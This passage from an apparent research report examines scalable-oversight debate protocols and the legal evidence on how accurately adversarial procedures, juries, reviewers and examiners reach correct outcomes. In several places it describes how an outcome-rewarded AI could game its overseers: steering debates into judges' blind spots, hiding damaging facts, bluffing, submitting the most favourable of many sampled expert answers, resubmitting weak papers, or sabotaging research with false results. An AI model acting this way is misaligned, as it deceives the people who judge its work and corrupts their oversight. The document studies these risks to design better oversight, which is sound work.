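Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different solution. The prover, Alice, answers the question and breaks her argument into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, not find the flaw. Alice picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge. In each round, Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly and loses if she got it wrong. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers. Alice may also get a small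 reward at the start, and the more probable Bob thinks her answer is, the more likely she is to get it.

If Alice offers ten subclaims and neither she nor Bob can tell which one is false, Bob can give each a 0.9 probability of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, and his estimate for it is only 0.1 too low. If she tries the same thing in the next round, his error is at most 0.01. Alice therefore gains very little from obfuscation.

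The guarantee has two main conditions. Alice must be able to find an argument in which she knows the answer to every subclaim, and the argument must be stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. The claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4, so each supporting study would need about a 25% chance of being wrong before the claim could be certain to be wrong. A proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary, has a ρ of 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough.

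An honest Alice who meets both conditions earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the depth of the recursion. Bob can reply to any dishonest strategy in a way that limits her average reward to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. He needs more computing power than Alice, but not vastly more as long as each argument has few subclaims. The protocol errs on the side of safety by rejecting correct arguments that are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect legal arguments and empirical science, which combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, to be stable in practice.

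The guaranteed reward for honesty can be small, though. With a ρ of 4 and a depth of 3, it is 1/256, which noise in training could easily obscure. Three of the paper's authors found an error in the original main theorem, and a July 2026 revision fixes it with a new definition of stability. UK AISI's research agenda listed an empirical test of the protocol as work still to do.

### From a winning strategy to a trained model

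A proof that honesty wins doesn't show that training will produce an honest model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what else a developer would have to show. It imagines an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to show that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest once in use, and that its work can tolerate occasional errors. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk by one of the sketch's authors, describes the theoretical task as showing that every equilibrium of the debate game is honest. Evidence about what training produces has to come from experiments.

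Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that earlier theory assumes the debaters already know the judge's standards. In their model, the debaters have to learn those standards from the verdicts. For some problems, opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate make only a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments for what they will learn from the verdict, even if they risk losing.

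Wrong verdicts can also do more damage than wrong labels. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that debaters can learn with d mistakes if the judge is perfect. On these problems, k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary learning from labelled answers, k wrong labels cause about k mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. The d × k result is a worst case, so it needn't conflict with Rad and colleagues' finding that random errors mostly slow training down.

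Systematic errors are a more direct threat. Debate theory usually treats human judgement as an oracle whose answers to simple questions are, in effect, right by definition. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can steer the argument towards any blind spots the judge has, a point he developed with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). A dishonest debater can then win even if the judge is usually reliable. Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) explains that a low error rate offers little protection because the questions that reach the judge at the end of a debate may be very different from the ones people normally answer. A judge who is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong about most of the questions that a skilled liar brings up.

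Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. If three jurors each err on 20% of questions, independently of one another, the majority errs on about 10%. But if a shared bias gives each juror a 60% chance of getting a certain question wrong, the majority of a three-person jury is wrong 65% of the time, and the majority of an eleven-person jury 75%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) offers some evidence that shared errors limit the benefit of adding jurors. It tested panels made up of copies of one AI model and found no significant improvement when the number of judges rose from three to seven.

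### Conditions that both theories share

Both the courtroom models and debate theory depend on someone losing whenever the judge gets it wrong. Two AI models with opposite rewards in the same case meet this condition. Rewarding a model when a journal accepts its papers does not meet it, because referees usually lose nothing by missing an error. Two models negotiating a deal also fail to meet it if both would benefit from keeping a third party misinformed.

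The opponent also needs access to the facts and the ability to use them. Debate can work well for code review if the critic can open the same files and run the same tests as the author. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an argument about a large software change narrows to which version of a library is installed, and a person can check that without understanding the rest. Debate works much less well in a lawsuit against a company if only the company's model can search its internal email. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends checking two things before using debate to assign rewards: whether the critic spots errors better than the judge does alone, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims instead of trusting them.

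Competition between advocates brings out the truth only if lies are penalized or easy to check. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with AI feedback, includes instructions for the judge to reject any mathematical solution that relies on an advanced outside result without proving it, and a warning that the debater may cite results that don't exist. A sales model faces no comparable check if the buyer must decide before testing the product.

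Training is most likely to violate the requirement that advocates can't predict the judge's mistakes. A human lawyer appears before any one judge a limited number of times, but a single AI judge may score a model's arguments many thousands of times, which gives the model many chances to learn where the judge goes wrong. AI judges also tend to err by accepting wrong answers, which rewards bluffing. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), these mistakes made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of 20 conditions. Rotating between judges helps only if they make different mistakes.

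Unlike the courtroom models, debate theory requires a debater who is free to choose which answer to defend. A developer can arrange this by having the model commit to an answer before the opponent speaks, but a law firm's model can't have that freedom because it has to argue the client's side.

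## How accurately do adversarial procedures find the facts?

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the facts and can check whether a procedure finds them. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) knew of only four experiments that had compared how well adversarial and inquisitorial procedures find facts. Real courts decide far more cases, but researchers can't check the verdicts against known facts, so they have to estimate the courts' errors indirectly.

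### A fact that one side wants to hide

One of the four experiments, by Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000), tested whether each procedure brought out a hidden fact. The inquisitorial procedure did better when only one party knew the fact, while the adversarial procedure did better when the parties' information was correlated, so that each side had some clue to what the other knew.

*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) describes a trade-off that probably explains this, between the parties' greater knowledge and an ideal inquisitor's neutrality. Suppose the seller of a house knows that the cellar floods. If a neighbour has mentioned damp to the buyer, the buyer's lawyer knows what to ask about and has a stronger motive than any judge to keep asking. If the buyer has heard nothing, the lawyer knows no more than the judge, and a judge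 who leaves the investigation to the parties won't ask either, so the seller can hide the flooding by keeping quiet. In the paper's own model, where an adversarial court compares each side's most favourable evidence and an inquisitor averages a sample, neither procedure is always better.

In Shin's theory, a judge who has to decide without learning the fact should count the lack of proof against the party who could more easily have proved a good case. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, found that the people playing judge did not reason this way. Those in the adversarial version of the experiment were more inclined to split the money equally than those in the inquisitorial version.

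Splitting the stake when neither side has proof can lead to worse decisions. In the earlier example of Shin's argument, where a plaintiff with a good case could prove it more easily than a defendant with one, neither side has proof in 40% of cases, and the defendant is in the right in three quarters of those. A judge who works this out rules for the defendant, while one who splits the stake gives half of it to the wrong party every time. An AI model that hid a damaging fact from a judge who splits would earn half the reward instead of none.

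### What advocates look for and what they pass on

*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) studied the evidence before it reached a judge. In the study, 104 first-year law students acted as attorneys in a stabbing case. Zemp had knocked his friend Adams to the floor of a tavern and thrown something at him, and Adams had stabbed Zemp with a piece of glass. The question was whether Adams had acted in justified self-defence.

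Each student had five chances to buy facts, at a price that rose with each purchase, and then chose which facts to pass on. The researchers told half the students to advance one party's interests and said that their pay would depend partly on the verdict, which amounts to an outcome reward. They told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, with pay that did not depend on the result. They also set the share of favourable facts that each student found at 25%, 50% or 75%.

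The partisans searched harder only when the evidence was going against them. With 25% of the facts in their favour, they bought an average of 24.5 facts against a neutral opponent and 27.5 against another partisan, compared with 19.0 and 21.5 for neutral students. The partisans then passed on almost nothing that hurt their own side, while neutral students passed on roughly the mix they had found.

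Lind and colleagues combined the students' choices into pairs to see what a judge would have received. The table gives the share of facts favouring the first attorney's side. (Where both attorneys had the same role, the last column is simply the first seen from the other side.)

| Attorneys | 25% favourable when found | 50% favourable when found | 75% favourable when found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neutral | about 25% | about 50% | about 75% |
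| First partisan, second neutral | about 33% | 60% | 88% |
| Both partisan | about 36% | about 50% | about 64% |

Two partisan attorneys made a lopsided case look closer than it was, nearly all because the one with the weak case bought more facts. That attorney bought 27.5 facts, about 7 of them favourable, while the attorney with the strong case bought 17.0, about 13 of them favourable. If each had presented only the favourable facts, the judge would have seen 7 against 13, or 35% for the weaker side.

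Whether the losing side's extra search helps depends on why the evidence was lopsided. If the first facts to turn up were unrepresentative, the search corrects the error, whereas neutral attorneys would pass it on to the judge. If the facts really favoured one side by three to one, the search keeps the judge from seeing how strong that side's case is. Lind and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Their experiment could not show which is more common, because it did not measure whether a judge reached the right verdict. It did give evidence against the claim that adversaries bring more facts to court. The pairs presented between 18 and 20 different facts on average, with no reliable difference between the arrangements.

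A partisan paired with a neutral attorney gained 8 to 13 percentage points regardless of the evidence. Many approvals have a similar imbalance. The neutral attorney in the experiment could at least buy facts independently, which a journal referee usually can't.

The weaker side in the experiment could also afford to keep searching. In *Adversarial Inquisitions*, Findley (2012) argues that US criminal defendants often can't, and cites a study in which court-appointed lawyers in New York had investigated only 27% of their homicide cases. Without that extra search, partisanship doesn't correct a bad sample of evidence.

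### Partisans, witnesses and the people who judge them

Working for one side also changes what people believe. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experimental research, describes an experiment in which participants randomly assigned to represent a plaintiff or a defendant became partisan but still thought of themselves as impartial. An investigator in that position could leave out unhelpful evidence because they judged it unimportant, without intending to mislead anyone.

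Witnesses can be affected too. Findley describes an experiment by Sheppard and Vidmar in which witnesses' testimony shifted in favour of whichever simulated lawyer had interviewed them. In another, by Wells and colleagues, warning prosecution witnesses that they would face hostile cross-examination made them more confident, especially when they were mistaken.

That matters because confident eyewitnesses make guilty verdicts substantially more likely, according to a meta-analysis that Engel cites. Engel also reports that cross-examination and similar safeguards are largely ineffective against mistaken eyewitness evidence, and that even experts are poor at detecting when a witness is lying. The threat of cross-examination might therefore make a mistaken witness more convincing, though each step of that argument comes from a separate experiment.

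Adversarial procedure may still help with a judge's prejudices. In a 1972 experiment, Thibaut, Walker and Lind deliberately biased participants against one party before the evidence began. Engel reports that these participants ended up less biased after an adversarial presentation than after an inquisitorial one. The advantage is narrow, because hearing both sides can weaken a judge's first impression without helping the judge tell which witness is right.

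### People often prefer the adversarial procedure

In *Reactions to Procedural Models for Adjudicative Conflict Resolution*, 178 people in the United States, Britain, France and West Germany imagined themselves as a plaintiff or defendant and rated four ways of settling the dispute. They generally preferred procedures that left disputants more control, even in countries without adversarial courts. Crombag (2003) also says in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* that experimental subjects prefer adversarial procedures, whatever system they are used to.

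These ratings measure how fair or attractive a procedure seems to the people in it, so they are no evidence that it reaches correct decisions. A disputant can reasonably want a say in how the dispute is settled, and one with a bad case has reason to dislike a procedure that finds facts well. An AI arbitrator rewarded for the parties' satisfaction could learn to let them run the case even when this leads to more mistakes.

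### Counting wrongful convictions

To study how often real courts convict innocent people, researchers can start with exonerations, in which officials clear someone whom a court had convicted. It is hard to know which convictions to divide them by to get an error rate. US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia once put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%. He had divided the known exonerations, nearly all from a small subset of murder and rape cases, by all felony convictions, including those for burglary and drug possession. Hardly anyone reinvestigates a burglary conviction, so researchers can infer very little from the small number of exonerations about how many burglary convictions are wrong.

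*Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) looks instead at death penalty cases, which lawyers and courts examine repeatedly while an execution is possible. A large share of the mistakes in these cases may therefore eventually come out. Death sentences made up less than 0.1% of US prison sentences but about 12% of known exonerations from 1989 to early 2012.

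Of the 7,482 people sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004, courts and officials had exonerated 117, or 1.6%, through proceedings that began by the end of 2004. That percentage understates the error rate, partly because many of the prisoners had arrived on death row recently and exonerations took about ten years on average. Another 36% had moved from death row to ordinary imprisonment, where the search for errors largely stops. Gross and colleagues estimate that prisoners no longer facing execution were exonerated at about one eighth the rate of those still facing it.

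They corrected for this with survival analysis, which compares the exonerations at each stage with the number of people still under threat of execution. Suppose courts sentence 1,000 people to death. Over ten years they exonerate 20, then move 480 others to ordinary prisons. Over the next ten years they exonerate 10 of the 500 who remain. A simple count gives 30 in 1,000, or 3%. But someone who stayed on death row throughout had a 2% chance of exoneration in each decade, or about 4% in all. This kind of calculation on the real records gave an estimate of at least 4.1%.

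Gross and colleagues call the figure conservative because some innocent prisoners would never be exonerated, however long the scrutiny lasted. But exoneration is a legal decision too, and may sometimes free a guilty person. The estimate also can't be extended to ordinary crimes. About 95% of US felony convictions come from negotiated guilty pleas, usually without a court hearing any evidence, and the rate of false convictions among them could be higher or lower.

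DNA testing can show more directly whether a verdict was correct. The legal scholar Michael Risinger studied people sentenced to death between 1982 and 1989 for murders that included rape. Gross and colleagues report his estimate that DNA would have exonerated 3.3% of them by February 2006 if biological samples had been available in every case. This is close to the 4.1% estimate and depends less on how persuasive a prisoner's lawyers were. But it rests on only 11 exonerations, and the method works only for crimes where the culprit leaves biological traces that settle guilt.

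### Asking the judge what the jury should have done

Another approach compares juries' verdicts with the judges' own views, and needs no exonerations. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel did this in the 1950s for more than 3,500 US criminal trials, asking the judges how they would have decided each case. They published the results in *The American Jury* (1966). The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a US research organisation, collected similar answers in 2000 and 2001 for 290 trials in Los Angeles, Washington, the Bronx and the Arizona county that includes Phoenix. In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues found essentially the same rate of agreement as Kalven and Zeisel had.

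Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, sets out the figures, leaving aside trials where the jury couldn't reach a verdict:

| Judge and jury | Kalven and Zeisel | NCSC |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| Both acquit | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 2.3% | 5.5% |

Judges and juries agreed in 80% of the earlier cases and 77% of the later ones. Much of that agreement could be chance, because both usually convict. If they had kept their overall conviction rates but chosen the defendants at random, they would have agreed 62% of the time.

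Spencer turns agreement into an estimate of accuracy without assuming that the judge is right. Suppose judge and jury are each correct with probability p and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If judge and jury agree in 77% of cases, the equation puts the accuracy of each at 87%, and if they agree in 80%, it gives 89%. The equation also has a second solution, in which both are usually wrong, and agreement rates alone can't rule it out. Spencer thinks these figures are probably too high. For example, if judges are ten percentage points more accurate than juries, the jury's estimated accuracy in the NCSC cases falls to 82%.

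Shared mistakes are the greater danger. A judge and jury who hear the same mistaken eyewitness may both convict an innocent person, and the method would count their agreement as evidence of accuracy. If shared mistakes and other common influences accounted for 10 of the 77 points of agreement, the formula would put accuracy at only 79%. Developers who check one AI judge against another face the same problem if both tend to make the same mistakes.

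Accuracy also varies with the difficulty of the case. In a subset of Kalven and Zeisel's trials, judge and jury agreed in 614 of the 675 cases where the judge called the evidence clear, but in only 307 of the 516 where it was close. Spencer's formula converts those agreement rates into estimated accuracies of about 95% and 72%. Verdicts are therefore least informative as a reward in close cases, where good advocacy could most easily change the result.

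### Two kinds of mistake

Spencer added judges' and jurors' ratings of the strength of the evidence so that he could separate false convictions from false acquittals. He fitted a statistical model in which each defendant has an unobserved true status, guilty or not guilty. He then estimated the statuses and error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts and ratings.

In the simpler of the two versions of the model he considers usable, about 72% of the NCSC defendants were guilty. Juries convicted 86% of the guilty and 25% of the innocent. On those figures, about 10% of convicted defendants were innocent, and about 32% of acquitted defendants were guilty. The uncertainties are large. The 25% has a standard error of seven percentage points, and it is 20% in the other version.

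The 10% estimate need not contradict the 4.1% estimate from death row, because the two cover different kinds of cases and exonerations miss some errors. Spencer's "not guilty" group may also include people who committed the crime but could not be convicted on the evidence. The NCSC courts are not a representative sample either. The researchers chose two of the four because their juries often failed to agree.

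In the simpler version of the model, judges would have convicted 98% of the guilty and 37% of the innocent. They were right more often than juries, 88% of the time compared with 83%, but were no better at telling the guilty from the innocent. The gap between the two conviction rates, which measures discrimination, was 61 percentage points for both judges and juries. Judges were more accurate because they convicted more readily and most defendants were guilty. Convicting everyone would have been right 72% of the time, with zero discrimination.

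These estimates give a rough idea of what a verdict would reward. Take a prosecution model that earns 1 for each conviction and can choose which defendants to charge. With the jury's figures, the earlier formula for average reward gives

W = 0.72 × 0.86 + 0.28 × 0.25 = 0.69

W would rise by 0.061 if the model chose guilty defendants ten percentage points more often, and by 0.028 if it persuaded juries to convict ten percentage points more of the innocent. Being right about guilt would therefore raise W about twice as much as an equal increase in convictions of the innocent. But a model that has to take the cases it is given can't choose guilty defendants more often. The figures are also for juries listening to human lawyers, and training could change how often juries convict the innocent.

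False acquittals are much harder to check than false convictions. Wrongly acquitted people have no reason to seek a new investigation, as wrongly convicted people do, and the US Constitution's double jeopardy rule generally prevents a second prosecution for the same offence. Spencer's 32% therefore depends on his statistical assumptions, and there is no list of known errors to check it against. A developer could use exonerations to withdraw some of the rewards a prosecution model had received for convicting innocent people, but would have no similar way to correct a defence model's rewards for false acquittals.

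### The same case under two procedures

All these court figures come from the United States, so they can't show whether an inquisitorial court would have made fewer mistakes. Comparing error rates between countries wouldn't show this either, because their laws, police and mix of cases differ. A proper comparison would put the same cases through both procedures.

Murray's *A Comparative Law Experiment* describes a small test from 1997, in which his students at Harvard Law School tried the same simulated road accident under American and German civil procedure. A student passenger had injured his back in a collision at a junction. His driver had admitted doing 50 miles an hour in a 25 zone. The other driver insisted that she had stopped at her stop sign, but a neighbour had seen a car enter the junction without stopping. The same students played the witnesses and decided the facts in both trials,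 but different students acted as lawyers. The lawyers in the American trial began with a full file of witness statements and reports, while those in the German trial had only their own client's material and public records.

Murray warns that one simple case can't establish an advantage for either system. The people deciding the facts took part in both trials, so what they learned in one could affect their decision in the other. The exercise was based on a real lawsuit from 1974, so a difference between the two results would not have shown which was correct.

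## What besides the truth decides verdicts, approvals and deals?

People who train software on recorded outcomes sometimes treat the outcome as the right answer. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes complaints about financial companies and records whether each company gave the customer money or other relief. *NLP-based detection of systematic anomalies among the narratives of consumer complaints* (2023) defines every complaint that won relief as "meritorious" and discusses training classifiers on these records to help decide future complaints. But the company that decides on relief also pays for it. It might pay to get rid of a persistent customer, or refuse because the letter was hard to follow. A model rewarded for the outcome can learn to use things other than merit that sway such decisions, like skilled advocacy or a polished letter.

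### The lawyer

Clients with strong cases may attract better lawyers, so a lawyer's win rate depends on the cases as well as the lawyer. Researchers can separate the two where courts assign lawyers in rotation. In Philadelphia, from 1993, the public defender's office represented every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer, and judges appointed private lawyers for the other four. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compared the results for 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

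By their formal arraignment, only 59.2% of defendants first assigned a public defender still had one, while 15.5% of those first assigned a private lawyer had switched to a public defender. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared the groups as first assigned and scaled up the difference to account for the switching. Of the defendants first assigned private lawyers, 26.2% received life sentences, compared with 19.5% of those first assigned public defenders, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. The share who had a public defender at arraignment differed by 43.7 points between the groups, so having one lowered the chance of a life sentence by about 6.7/0.437, or 15 points. The table gives their preferred estimates, which also adjust for the defendant's age, record and charges.

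| Outcome | Defendants first assigned private lawyers | Estimated effect of having a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | −3.7 points (could be chance) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | −11.0 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | −16.1 points |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | −2.6 years |
| Guilty plea | 28.1% | +21.3 points |

The public defenders' clients were about as likely as the other defendants to be convicted of something, but less likely to be convicted of murder. They also pleaded guilty far more often. Anderson and Heaton suggest that public defenders persuaded more clients to plead guilty to lesser charges. If so, part of the effect came from bargaining rather than from arguing in court. Bargaining may not explain all of it, though. In 89 cases with two defendants, one with each kind of lawyer, courts acquitted 25 of the public defenders' clients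 of all charges, compared with 16 of the other defendants.

Judges and lawyers whom Anderson and Heaton interviewed attributed the difference in results between private lawyers and public defenders to preparation. A private lawyer received a flat $2,000 for preparing a murder case for trial, however long it took, and needed a judge's approval to pay for an expert witness. The public defenders worked in pairs on salary and had investigators and their own budget for experts.

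The study can't show which lawyers brought the verdicts closer to the truth. Better preparation may have prevented wrongful murder convictions, helped guilty people avoid conviction, or both. Either way, two defendants facing the same evidence could receive different labels, and a model given only the facts of the case would have no information to explain the difference.

Anderson and Heaton also show that a naive comparison can easily mislead. When they ignored the original assignment and adjusted only for the defendants' recorded characteristics, as most earlier research had done, public defenders appeared to make no difference to murder convictions. A developer who compares two legal models by their win rates in live use could make the same mistake if law firms give one of them the easier cases.

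Lawyers within a single office also get different results. Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, studied 76 public defenders in the Las Vegas area, whose office had assigned them 11,866 felony cases at random. Clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability were 14 percentage points less likely to be locked up than clients of one at the 10th. Average time behind bars was 17% shorter for clients of a lawyer with ten years in the office than for clients of a first-year lawyer. Where a lawyer had gone to law school made no detectable difference.

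*Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026) found a smaller gap for misdemeanours in the Texas county that includes Austin. Moving from a lawyer at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raised the chance of a dismissal by 6 percentage points, from an average of 53%. Here the better lawyers tended to have less experience, so it's hard to say in general what successful lawyers do right. The effect came mainly from legally ambiguous cases, and probably from work before trial, such as dealing with prosecutors. Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* compared co-defendants in San Francisco and found that public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22%.

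A model that acts as the lawyer would earn reward for whatever produces these gaps. If that is mostly careful investigation, the model would learn something useful. But dismissals and lighter charges can also come from knowing which prosecutor is overworked, and none of these studies separates the two causes.

### Parties who go to court again and again

In a 1974 essay, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, the American legal scholar Marc Galanter argued that some parties would have an advantage even if both sides had equally good lawyers. He contrasted "one-shotters", such as a person injured in a car crash, with "repeat players", such as the insurance company on the other side. The insurer has handled thousands of similar claims. It knows what they are usually worth, it wrote the policy, and its staff know the court's officials. It can also risk losing one case to follow the strategy that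 works best on average, while the injured person has only one case and may need the money soon.

A repeat player, such as an insurer, can also try to shape the law. It can pay to settle a case that might set a bad precedent, then fight a later one with more favourable facts. The resulting rulings may all be correct on their own facts and still create a body of precedent that favours insurers.

Galanter's essay relies more on reasoning than on measurement, and repeat players may also win because they have learned to avoid bad cases. But a widely used AI model could have the advantages he describes to an unusual degree. A model that handled a hundred thousand insurance claims a year would generate data on how every court and claims office responds, and training on the results would teach it tactics based on those responses.

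### Experts who lean towards the side that hired them

Parties also pay for much of the expert evidence. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, hired 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two widely used tests of the risk of reoffending, and those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores.

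The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the four offenders came from real cases and that the bias was much larger on the more subjective test, which asks a clinician to rate psychopathic traits. The other test relies more on standardised scoring, which leaves less room for a sympathetic reading.

In a later experiment, Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child sexual abuse case and asked how credible the child's statement was. Each participant supposedly worked for the defence, for the lawyer representing the child's side, or for the court. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the statement than those on the child's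 side did. A structured method, in which participants checked each piece of evidence against several competing explanations, did not significantly reduce this difference.

Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier experiments. In one, researchers tried to create this bias with letters from the two sides and failed. So being hired by one side doesn't always bias an expert. When it does, checking only the expert's conclusion may miss the bias, which can lie in which facts the expert chose to discuss.

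Lawyers can also look for experts who already agree with them, which *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* investigates. This can skew the evidence even when every expert is honest. If ten unbiased experts estimate the same risk and their errors follow a bell curve, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the truth on average. Consulting ten human experts is expensive, but a legal model could ask an AI expert the same question ten times for almost nothing and submit the most helpful answer. If the court sees only that answer, a reward for winning encourages the model to do this.

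### Disputes that never reach a verdict

Most disputes end without a verdict, and those that reach one are atypical. In 1984, the legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein published the standard model of this selection effect. In their model, both sides estimate who would win at trial, and they settle unless their estimates differ by more than the trial would cost.

Suppose a plaintiff sues for $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $15,000. If the plaintiff thinks her chance of winning is P, she will accept any offer above P × $100,000 − $15,000. If the defendant thinks her chance is D, he will pay up to D × $100,000 + $15,000. They go to trial only if she wants more than he will pay, which happens when P exceeds D by more than 0.30.

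Now suppose that both sides can judge strong and weak cases to within a few percentage points, so these cases never reach trial. In close cases, where the plaintiff's true chance of winning is 50%, each side is equally likely to guess 30% or 70%. They fail to agree only when the plaintiff guesses 70% and the defendant guesses 30%, which happens in a quarter of close cases.

| Kind of case | Number | Plaintiff's true chance of winning | Trials |
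|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 600 | 95% | 0 |
| Close | 200 | 50% | 50 |
| Weak | 200 | 5% | 0 |

If every case went to trial, plaintiffs would win 68%. In the 50 cases that do go to trial, they win about half. Someone who had only the court's records would conclude that plaintiffs are right about half the time, and the records would look the same if there had been 600 weak cases and 200 strong ones.

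The win rate at trial is close to 50% only under particular assumptions, including that both sides have the same amount at stake. Suppose the defendant is a company and a public defeat would cost it another $50,000 in lost business. In the cases that went to trial before, it would now pay up to 0.3 × $150,000 + $15,000, or $60,000, to settle. The plaintiff would accept $55,000, so these cases would settle too. The company would still go to trial when it was confident enough of winning, so its trial record would overstate how often it was in the right. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in 1996 that if one side has private information, plaintiffs could win any percentage of trials, from almost none to almost all.

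Very few real cases reach trial. In US federal courts in 2022, according to the Pew Research Center, 89.5% of criminal defendants pleaded guilty, 8.2% had their cases dismissed and 2.3% went to trial. Only 290 of nearly 72,000 defendants were acquitted at trial. Galanter found that the share of federal civil cases ending in a trial fell from 11.5% in 1962 to 1.8% in 2002, and it has since dropped below 1%. Some of the other civil cases settle, judges dismiss some, and defendants lose others by default because they never respond. Abrams and Yoon cite a 1994 estimate that two thirds of civil cases ended without a definitive ruling from a judge. The terms of private settlements are usually confidential, so the records often don't show which side did better.

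Training data made of verdicts would therefore contain few easy cases, where the right answer is clearest and the label would be most reliable. A model would learn mostly from close cases, where Spencer estimates that juries are right about 72% of the time. It might then give an obviously hopeless claim even odds, because its training data contained nothing similar.

Adding guilty pleas to the data would fill some of the gap, but a plea is a different kind of label. It shows that the defendant preferred the offer to a trial, which depends on the sentence they risked at trial as well as on guilt. Suppose an innocent defendant has a 30% chance of being convicted at trial and sentenced to ten years in prison, and the prosecutor offers one year in return for a guilty plea. Going to trial means three years in prison on average, so the plea is attractive despite the defendant's innocence. The National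 Registry of Exonerations, an American database, lists hundreds of people whom officials cleared after they had pleaded guilty.

A model that decides when to settle can also create a selection effect. Suppose a developer rewards a plaintiff's model for the percentage of trials it wins. The model could refuse every offer in strong cases and accept whatever the defendant offered in the rest. If it won 95% of the strong cases, it would win 95% of its trials without arguing any better, while clients with close cases settled for too little. Rewarding the money recovered across all cases would remove that incentive, but the reward would then depend mostly on settlements.

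### Examiners and committees who disagree

Approvals leave a more complete record, because a patent office or conference has to decide on everything it receives. But the decision depends a good deal on who makes it. Patent examiners in the same technical field grant very different shares of the applications they handle, and applicants can't choose their examiner. In their paper on the "patent lottery", Joan Farre-Mensa, Deepak Hegde and Alexander Ljungqvist used these differences to study start-ups applying for their first patent. Start-ups that got a patent because they got a lenient examiner had, on average, 55% higher employment growth and 80% higher sales growth five years later. A start-up's success therefore can't confirm that the examiner was right to grant the patent, since having a patent helps start-ups succeed.

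Some of the variation among examiners is predictable. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman followed individual US examiners through promotions that reduced the time allowed for each application. After a promotion, examiners searched less thoroughly and granted more patents, and the additional patents were below average in quality. Less time raised f, the rate at which false claims succeed. A model that wrote applications could exploit this by making them slow to check.

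In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 166 papers to two separate peer-review committees, which disagreed on 43 of them (26%). They repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 203 (23%). These figures understate how inconsistent the committees were, because both rejected most papers and would often have agreed by chance. In 2021, about half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

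This gives a rough estimate of how well committees distinguish deserving papers from the rest. Suppose a quarter of papers deserve acceptance, each committee accepts a quarter, and half of those it accepts would fail with the other committee. If the committees make mistakes independently, each must accept about 68% of the deserving papers and 11% of the rest. The difference, 58 points before rounding, is close to the 61 points that Spencer's model gave for juries. The estimate is probably too high, because committees can share weaknesses, as judges and juries can. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later found that reviewers' scores for accepted papers did not correlate with the number of citations those papers received.

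Even when reviewers disagree at random, resubmitting a paper raises its chance of acceptance. An undeserving paper with an 11% chance each time has about a 36% chance of being accepted at least once in four independent attempts. A developer who rewards a model for the first acceptance and ignores earlier rejections would therefore reward it for resubmitting weak papers, and a model can submit far more papers than a human author.

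### Complaints written with AI

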